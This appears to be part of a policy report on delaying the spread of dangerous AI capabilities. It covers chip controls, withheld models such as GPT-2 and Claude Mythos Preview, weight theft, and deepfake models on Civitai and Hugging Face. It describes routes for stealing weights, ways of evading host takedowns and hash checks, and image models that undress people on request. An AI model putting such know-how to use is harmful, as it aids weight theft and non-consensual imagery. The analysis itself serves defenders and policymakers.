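Chip controls probably delay followers by a matter of months. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, and each was still five months behind at release, its newest model would be 11 months behind on average instead of eight. This three-month increase is a low estimate, since Moonshot would also have less compute for each model. The delay formula gives a similar figure for a developer that loses half its compute, if copying costs fall 15-fold a year. Neither figure applies to people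 who download a finished model or train a small one.

Controls on chip manufacturing and sales need the cooperation of unusually few companies. Nvidia and the server makers can stop most shipments by themselves, and they reportedly stopped deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries after the November rule, according to Nanos and colleagues. Rules on chip rentals involve many more companies, because each data center has to find out who its customers are and who owns those customers. Some data centers have strong reasons not to look closely.

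The main weakness of chip controls has been that developers find ways around them. The rule should make large rentals harder, but it may push some developers toward smuggling, which is illegal but evidently still possible. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that Chinese developers may also move training to China and use overseas chips only to run finished models.

Much of the harm falls on legitimate users. Companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that wants its own AI servers may now have to wait for a license, although it has nothing to do with China. Chinese scientists who need the same chips for medicine or climate research lose access along with chatbot developers. Customers elsewhere may benefit, since data centers in Asia have begun looking for American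 clients to replace Chinese ones. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost 7 percent less in late November than at the end of October, but weaker demand may explain some of the drop, since AI companies' shares were also falling.

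## Withheld models and the time they give defenders

Chip controls slow almost everything a follower does, while a developer that withholds a model can be more selective. It can keep a dangerous capability from the public, give early access to the people who have to defend against it, and release it when they are ready. How well this works depends on how soon someone else gets an equivalent model and how much the defenders get done before then.

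### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to give defenders time by withholding a model. The model, GPT-2, could continue a sentence into several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI worried about fake news and spam, so it released only a small version with 124 million weights and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

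Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, had already released an equivalent model of the same size in August. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they assembled a substitute from the description in its paper. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept such a model from the public for about six months.

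The company used some of that time for research. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the 355-million-weight version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million version, public by August, accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, so the last stage held back very little. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. This was probably because GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing rather than because the staged release worked, since no wave of misuse followed the full release either.

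### The access ratchet

GPT-2 set off a debate about whether AI researchers should publish everything. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, tried to work out when delaying a release helps, without taking a side on any particular release. Finished software helps people with little skill or only a casual interest in causing harm. Weights, code and training data help those who have some technical ability but no research team. Publicity helps people who had not realized that a technology could be useful to them.

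Measures against one of these can make another worse. Telling phone companies that criminals could clone voices may persuade them to make caller numbers harder to fake, but it also gives criminals the idea. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-2, because calling a model too dangerous to release tends to make people want one.

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a progression from a capability that few people know about, to an easy-to-use tool, to regular and profitable misuse. They call it an "access ratchet" because society can rarely reverse a step. Face2Face, a technique that changes a person's expressions in a video in real time, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, so the lack of misuse was poor evidence that it was harmless. A delay is most valuable before somebody builds the tool.

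They also point out that agreements to hold back research may fail because "defectors" ignore them and gain an advantage over those who keep them. But they think a delay can still reduce harm if society uses the time to build defenses.

### Leaks and theft

Withholding a model gives defenders no time if its weights leak. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, when an unidentified user posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Within two weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect, and in July it released the next generation, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it.

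The leak happened because one recipient passed on the file, which required no hacking. If each recipient has a 1-in-200 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is 22 percent with 50 recipients and over 99 percent with 1,000. A developer that wants outside help with a dangerous model should therefore keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model there.

A closed model's weights can still be stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

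| Level | Attacker | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

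Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level was impossible to reach at the time and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to get there. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, restricting which software can read them, and preparing for disloyal employees.

The main public evidence of the companies' security is their own statements. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically, which puts it around the third level at best. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, a three-terabyte model would take five weeks to copy, which gives the company time to notice.

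Security has presumably improved since then, but outsiders can't tell by how much. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the leading laboratories still secure and police themselves, and that some intelligence officials fear China could steal their work. A developer at the third level can keep a model from criminals for months while a foreign intelligence service already has it.

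### Claude Mythos Preview

The largest test of restricted release so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), a software developer outside Anthropic, noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Mythos was a general-purpose model. Everyone without access therefore had to do without its harmless uses too.

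*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the partners had identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by late May. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers, but Mozilla would gain little by exaggerating how many vulnerabilities its browser had.

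Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Fewer vulnerabilities reached each successive step from the model's first report to a repair.

| Serious open-source vulnerabilities by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
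| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers had agreed to receive unchecked. Many were also recent, and the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days, so the count of 75 repairs was bound to be low. But some maintainers could not keep up and asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The program had reached about 200, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

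### How long the head start lasted

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, but OpenAI already had one. GPT-5.5 came out in April, the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model took over the institute's simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten and was the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but any lead Anthropic had over its closest rival was small.

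The restriction had more effect on open-weight developers, who could not train on answers from a model they could not use, but they could train on answers from other models. The US agencies' list of models that Zhipu allegedly copied includes GPT-5.5 but not Mythos. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about five months after the Mythos announcement, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI and Barry have measured. So there is little sign that withholding Mythos lengthened the lag, though it did let selected defenders use the model during those months while the public could not.

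How much better defenders' tools are during that time depends on how fast models improve. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, if attackers' models are five months behind, defenders' models can complete tasks about twice as long. With the eight-month doubling time that AISI had estimated the previous November, the tasks would be only about 1.5 times as long. AISI doesn't treat either trend as a forecast, and its longest tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models properly.

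The US government also tried withholding models when it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The controls at first banned foreign nationals inside and outside the country from using either model. The government relaxed them after about two weeks of talks with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks can hardly have delayed a serious copier, and the ban cut off customers who had nothing to do with hacking.

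Companies have since tried to withhold particular capabilities instead of whole models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. The following month Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Ordinary customers lose much less under this arrangement, but it depends on filters that can tell a defender from an attacker, and filters have been bad at that.

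### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public but moved up their switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

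Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so publishing the details could help attackers before anyone has replaced it. Security researchers have long kept flaws quiet until there is a fix, and treating the two sets of findings differently seems right.

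Withholding a model gives defenders time only until somebody else finds the same flaw. Suppose five other laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of finding it in a given year. The chance that all five miss it is 33 percent after one year and 11 percent after two. If two of them agree to stop looking, the chance that the other three miss it for a year is still only 51 percent. One discoverer's silence does not change these odds, and a pause has to include nearly everyone capable of the work to be effective.

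The companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, but two discoveries at about the same time suggest that each capable laboratory has a high chance of making one. VandeHei reports that Google had also made unexpectedly fast progress, though less than the other two. These laboratories use similar methods and hire from the same small group of people, so their success is weaker evidence about a laboratory with worse models. Everyone also now knows that there is something to find. OpenAI's delay in publishing GPT-3 at least kept rivals from learning that the approach worked, but governments can't persuade thousands of organizations to replace their cryptography without giving a reason.

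Reports conflict on whether the government also tried to stop the research. Unnamed sources told VandeHei that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, but he could not establish whether all of them did. On December 8, Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) that the agency disputed such accounts.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for disclosing discoveries carefully without slowing research. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for helping to found modern cryptography. She welcomes coordination between laboratories and security agencies, especially when defenders need time to assess and respond to a discovery. But she argues that cryptography became reliable because people spent decades trying to break it, and that slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries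 free to make the same discoveries. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

The best argument for a pause is that an adversary may not yet be able to make the discovery. According to VandeHei, the laboratories have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If only three companies can do this, and a foreign state's quickest route is to steal their results, a pause would leave no results to steal. That is a reasonable argument for a few months of caution about building a complete attack, but a poor one for not looking for weaknesses, because other developers will catch up and defenders would have had no warning. Some of the damage may also have been done already, since a spy can record encrypted messages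 today and read them once the method exists.

### What defenders do with the time

In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Glasswing figures give some idea of what defenders can do in a few months.

AI models now find possible vulnerabilities faster than people review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by October, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years. If about a quarter are serious, as Mythos Preview estimated for the earlier batch,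 reviewing those first would take six months. That is about as long as the lag, so it would leave no time to write or install repairs.

The rate of repair looks even worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

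These numbers make the program look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's own data and concluded that part of the criticism rests on a misreading. The numbers cover only open-source software, so they leave out the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Most of the findings are also unchecked candidates that nobody has yet asked a maintainer to fix. Even allowing for this, the backlog is large, and attackers with a similar model can look for the same flaws.

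Defenders fix vulnerabilities much faster when they control their own code. Companies using an Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks, with a model that was already on sale. A company can tell its engineers to drop other work, but an open-source maintainer may have to fit fixes around a day job. Funding maintainers might therefore add more protection than withholding a model for another month, and it would still help after the capability had spread.

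A security fix protects users only once they install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), written for Epoch AI, found that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into exploits before users received the fixes. Attempts on Google's Chrome failed, and both browsers now send out updates every week. Hospitals and water companies often take much longer to update their equipment, so a head start that protects browser users may do little for them.

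### Restriction or adaptation

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a capability will spread eventually. They disagree about how hard to resist it in the meantime.

Toner, who opposes making nonproliferation the main goal, proposes that governments plan around "adaptation buffers", which are much the same as preparation time, and use them to strengthen defenses. A buffer of five months is too short for a government to do much if work starts when the capability appears. But work can start earlier, because developers can often see a capability coming, and much of the preparation, such as faster updates and tested backups, is useful whichever model arrives first.

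*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to plan this work by separating measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For voice-cloning fraud, a company could require consent before copying a voice, a bank could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and a law could make banks compensate victims. The bank's new rule works against every voice generator, including ones that nobody has built yet. A fair criticism is that adaptation moves the cost from the developer to everyone else, and that small organizations are the least able to pay. That is a good reason to make developers contribute, but accepting a voice as proof of identity would still be unsafe.

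In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. This can be a problem for defenders, because a hospital needs a budget, a contractor and scheduled downtime to replace an old system, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. If organizations are slow to change, some of the harm could occur before they become resilient. Kapoor and colleagues propose reforming institutions so that they can change faster, which is surely necessary but will also be slow.

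Supporters of open release argue that withholding a model helps the wrong defenders. Anthropic chose who joined Glasswing, and most organizations that need protection were not among the 200. Anyone can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own systems and use it without permission, as Hugging Face's staff did after their security incident. These advantages grow as more defenders learn to use the models, but they do not require immediate release. If browser makers and operating system developers get six months to repair their products first, small organizations benefit from those repairs and can still have the open model afterwards. The argument for openness is strongest when the restriction has no end date or when the people who need access can't get it.

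The case for restriction is strongest for capabilities that could kill many people and that society cannot quickly defend against. Biological weapons are the usual example, although controls on laboratory materials can help even after a model has spread. A year's delay might help a great deal here, and blocking a narrow set of questions does little harm to ordinary users. Opponents reply that another developer may release the same capability anyway. They are often right, as GPT-2 and Mythos both suggest, so a developer that relies on withholding needs some reason to think its rivals are far behind or will hold back too.

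Restriction also gives a few people a lot of discretion. VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models through a process it keeps largely secret. Officials may have good reasons in each case, but software maintainers and hospitals can't use the delay to prepare if nobody tells them about it.

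## Studies of platforms that host models

A developer that has released a model's weights can no longer withhold them, but most people still download them from a website whose owner can remove them or make them harder to find. The largest of these model hosts, Hugging Face, had over 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). Civitai is smaller and specializes in image and video generators. Nearly all the research on hosts concerns faked pictures of real people, so it is a poor guide to how hosts would handle models that are good at hacking or biology.

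### More than storage

Hosts rank models in search results and list the popular ones. Civitai also displays sample images, so visitors can choose a model by looking at what it makes. It rewards creators with "Buzz", a currency that users can buy at 1,000 units to the dollar, and it ranked the makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard. Users can also post "bounties", which offer a reward for a particular model or image.

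Both companies also run models. Hugging Face's "Spaces" are small web apps, mostly built by users, that let anyone try a model in a browser. Civitai has its own image generator and lets users train LoRAs (small add-on files for an existing model) on its site. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users trained 446,000 LoRAs there in 2024.

A host can withdraw its services for a model without deleting the model's files. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes hosts that switched off a model's online demo, required an account, or made users accept a license before downloading. These measures hardly affect people who know how to run a model at home, but they can deter people who would have tried it only because it was easy.

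### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A moderator can see what is in a picture but can't tell what a model will produce by looking at it, because a model is a file of numbers whose output depends on what people ask for. Gorwa and Veale point out that a host could judge a model by its developer's intentions, by how people have used it, or by what it could do. But developers can lie about their intentions, and most misuse happens on computers the host can't monitor. A rule based on what a model could do would cover almost every good image generator.

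GitHub has treated similar programs differently. In 2018 it apparently required people to log in before downloading a popular face-swapping program, which was useful for satire as well as abuse. It dropped the requirement the next year. DeepNude, which undressed women in photographs, had no such innocent use, and GitHub quickly removed copies of it in 2019. Even this easy decision was hard to enforce, and Gorwa and Veale still found copies on GitHub in the fall of 2023.

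Hugging Face had no content policy for models in 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from a forum known for hateful content. The company's chief executive first suggested turning off the demo but leaving the model file up. The staff eventually blocked the model completely because they could not find a license or access rule limiting it to research.

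The following year, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently made China's president, Xi Jinping, sing. The stated reason was that the license of some underlying software prohibited "religious and political activities". GitHub had apparently kept similar voice models online after a Chinese request to remove them. Enforcing whatever license a developer writes can therefore suppress legitimate satire, and it does nothing about a harmful model whose license doesn't prohibit the harmful use.

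Civitai's early rules covered images rather than the models that made them. In 2023 it banned suggestive images of real people but kept hosting models that people could use to make them elsewhere. It promised human review of new images only from models that someone had marked as depicting a real person. When it began removing more material, one user reported spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared.

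### Almost 35,000 add-ons

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) made the best-known count of models of real people. They relied on the labels and descriptions that creators had attached to their files, and for ethical reasons did not generate any images. Civitai let creators tag a model "Celebrity", and an initial check showed that nearly all models with this tag were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person.

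By the end of 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four-fifths of the models also had a LoRA tag. Some of the people described as celebrities were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then checked a separate sample by hand, using the names and descriptions of models based on two families of open image generators, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux. They left out models with few downloads.

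| Base model and host | Models checked | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96 percent of the models of real people in this sample depicted women. The percentages for the two hosts are not strictly comparable, because the Civitai sample included only LoRAs. Still, nine-tenths of the models of real people were on Civitai, so Civitai alone could have removed most of them.

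These add-ons are easy to make. Some creators said they had used as few as 20 photographs. One video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on an expensive consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Both figures come from people promoting their own work, and a beginner would probably need longer.

We can't tell from the study how many sexual images people made. Creators tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude", but they had good reason to avoid explicit labels on a site that banned sexual images of real people. Download counts are also an uncertain measure, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of images with it.

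The base model also affects how easily people can make sexual add-ons. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 sexual models on Civitai based on version 2, compared with 37,075 based on version 1. That 199-fold difference exaggerates the filter's effect, because version 2 was unpopular in general. Their figures imply that version 1 also had about 80 times as many harmless models. Relative to harmless models, sexual models were about two and a half times as common for version 1 as for version 2. But some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images, so the filter may partly explain its unpopularity.

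### What Civitai's users wanted

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) analyzed data on more than 40 million images and 231,252 models from Civitai. It counted models of real people using Civitai's own "person of interest" flag instead of the "Celebrity" tag, and found 33,804, or 15 percent of all add-ons. The counts from the flag and the tag cover largely the same files, so adding them would double-count, but their agreement suggests that neither label was wildly inaccurate.

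The share of images that Civitai rated unsuitable for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. This seems to count every image above the mildest rating, so some may show nothing more explicit than revealing clothes. Automated classifiers also wrongly label pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Neither problem would easily explain why the share nearly doubled in two years, unless Civitai changed how it rated images.

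Wagner and Cetinic blame the site's rewards for part of this trend. But Hawkins and colleagues found that creators of celebrity models received only about $1,500 in tips altogether, or about four cents per model. If rewards mattered to creators, popularity and status probably motivated them more than money did.

The bounties are better evidence of what people would pay for. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of them, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62 percent were for a LoRA, which the requester could reuse. The researchers used a language model to find requests for pictures or models of real people, and a person checked the results, confirming 323 requests, 289 of them for depictions of women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but the language model was not given images for the bounties that Civitai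 had rated explicit, so it could have missed some.

Someone with no technical skill could offer a bounty for a stranger to make a reusable model of another person. Bounties paid an average of $5 to $6, though some requesters may have paid more privately. Most targets were famous, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a request for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

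Civitai banned bounties for content depicting real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. Civitai evidently recognized many of them, since they carried its standard warning about depicting real people, but it left them up. The warning was missing from 42 percent of the openly sexual requests, compared with 14 percent of the others.

### The ban of May 2025

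Civitai soon responded much more strongly to pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor after it had already stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. From May 23, 2025, users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card. Civitai's *Policy Update*, dated May 22, 2025, announced that the site would remove all models and images of real people, even innocent ones, and called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The company also cited new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

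Payment companies forced Civitai to delete at least 50,000 models. That number is consistent with the earlier counts, in which creators uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone. The payment companies had power over Civitai through its own income, and had little to do with the tiny amounts creators earned. Their pressure removed far more models than Civitai's earlier policies or years of bad publicity had.

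Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and other users organized to save them, with a program that moved files from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, over 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports. The copies had names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People had to know about a separate website, where they could look up a deleted model and follow a link to its new copy.

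### What displacement leaves of the gain

The ban is a useful natural experiment because payment companies dictated its timing, so it did not simply follow a fall in demand. Nobody has published a count of how often people downloaded these models before and after the ban. The best available figure is that about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared within two months, when archivists were still adding more.

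A tenth of the models could account for much more than a tenth of the use, because archivists would naturally save popular models first. In the data from Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most popular celebrity models were 0.3 percent of the total but had almost 10 percent of the downloads. Many people also had copies on their own computers, which no host could delete.

Even so, making models harder to find probably reduced their use. If finding the archive and the right file takes half an hour, many people who want a model of a certain actress may give up, although anyone who is determined can still get it. Kamachee and colleagues support this argument with a study of online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas someone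 who can't find a model for making faked nudes may try another tool. But Kamachee and colleagues note that many of the people who make such images are teenagers, who may not have the skill or patience to search for long.

The ban should also slow the making of new models. Archives only hold models that already exist, such as those of actresses, so they can't supply a new one of somebody's classmate. Now that Civitai doesn't allow such requests, a person without technical skills has to learn to train an add-on or find another seller. Tensor.Art, another host, also became less convenient in July, when it restricted models for pornography and models of real celebrities after similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

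Hugging Face could have detected the archivists' copies of deleted models by using hashes, as the archivists themselves did. Civitai identifies every model by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' hashes, and a reporter used their data to find the copies. A host could automatically compare each new upload with the same list, whatever the file's name. An uploader can evade this check by changing a single byte of a file, which changes its hash, but would have to do so for every file and update the archive's index.

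Hugging Face did much less. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models that Transformer's journalists had listed, and did not ban the few users who had uploaded many of them. A spokesperson said that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report what they found. This leaves the work to victims and journalists, who are unlikely to find a model called "LORA".

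The company's rules may have contributed. They prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a broader rule against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would have covered such models whether or not anyone used them for sexual images.

### The 2026 audit

A year later, people no longer needed a separate add-on for each person depicted, because an image-editing model can alter a single photograph by following a written instruction. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined how easily people could misuse such models through Hugging Face's Spaces.

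The researchers first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent checked their output for prohibited content, and none checked what users submitted. These figures exclude any safeguards inside the models, so the researchers also tested nine models that powered prominent image-editing Spaces, asking each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so at the first simple request.

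To learn what people asked for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified 73 percent as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the submitted picture, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved a recognizable public figure, but nobody knows how many of the other people were real.

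Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 percent a low estimate because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. However, some users may have reworded their requests and tried again after getting an error message, and the researchers could not identify repeat users because they did not record accounts. People refused by ordinary services may also have been especially likely to try an obscure Space. The result is strong evidence that many people attempt this kind of abuse on Hugging Face, but the percentage may not apply to Spaces in general.

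The researchers gave Hugging Face their findings before publication and incorporated some of its feedback, but they did not print a reply from the company. In a letter to Hugging Face dated two days after the report came out, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) questioned what the company is doing to protect women and children.

### Services that run the models

A company that runs a model for other people can monitor every request and add a filter for all users at once, while a company that only stores the model can monitor only the download.

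In July 2025 Stability AI changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in the site's own generator, and the change took effect there within days. The new terms had no comparable effect on people running previously downloaded copies on their own computers.

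This control is most valuable for models that hardly anyone can run at home, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most people who want to use it must go through a company with a data center, at least until a smaller model can do the same work.

Image generators run on home computers, so a service can't block access to them in the same way. It can still stop people who want something free that works immediately. Hugging Face could add one filter for all image-editing Spaces instead of leaving the job to each Space's author. Filters work better where abuse is common. In the audit, about 61 percent of all requests sought to sexualize a person in a picture. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of those requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, it would stop 549 abusive ones and about 20 others. On a Space where only one request in 100 was abusive, the same filter would block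 about 50 harmless requests out of 1,000 to stop nine abusive ones. Hacking requests are harder to filter than requests to undress someone in a photograph, because defenders send many of the same requests as hackers.

### What the law requires

Most law on hosting was written for pictures, text and video. Under EU law, a host can become liable if it knows about specific illegal content and fails to remove it promptly, but it doesn't have to investigate every upload. Gorwa and Veale noted that the strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Hugging Face probably had fewer. The draft of the EU's AI Act at the time barely considered hosts.

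In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudification", starting December 2. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban covers AI systems designed to make intimate images without consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. It targets the companies that develop these systems and the people who misuse them. How far it applies to hosts is less clear. A Space that undresses people looks like a prohibited system, but Hugging Face may only be running something a stranger built. A LoRA does nothing without a base model, so a court might not consider the file a system.

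British law is stricter about sexual images of children, covering data that someone could convert into such an image. Gorwa and Veale think a generative model could sometimes qualify. Transformer reported in July 2025 that sharing such images of adults without consent was illegal in Britain and the United States, but that neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools for making them. Britain has since taken steps against nudification apps, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

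### How much hosts can slow down

How long removing a model delays a user depends on whom the user wants to depict. The delay may be only half an hour of searching for a famous actress, but for a private person it may be the days a beginner needs to learn how to train an add-on, which is a much better result. Neither delay matters, though, if the host leaves up a free, unfiltered Space that will edit a photograph of the same woman in seconds.

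Very few companies have to cooperate to slow the spread of model add-ons. Civitai and Hugging Face could remove most of the add-ons that people find through ordinary searches, and a payment company can push a reluctant host to act within days. Payment pressure works best on hosts that sell to the people who use these add-ons. It is probably weaker against Hugging Face, which earns money from business customers and has investors such as Google and Nvidia. It also does little to stop volunteers from sharing files directly between their own computers.

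Organized groups can easily avoid a host's rules, though this is much harder for everyone else. The archivists needed only a few active uploaders, so hosts could have slowed their work considerably by banning those accounts and checking file hashes. Hosts would have to keep doing this because banned users can open new accounts.

Narrow rules place only modest limits on legitimate users. Civitai's ban on models of real people also removed models that people might have used to mock Vladimir Putin, and users can no longer share models of their own faces there. Allowing models with proof of the depicted person's consent would restore some of these uses, though not the satire. Payment companies have been less careful. Under their pressure, Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models in general, including those that don't depict real people.

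## Studies of apps and platforms that spread the results

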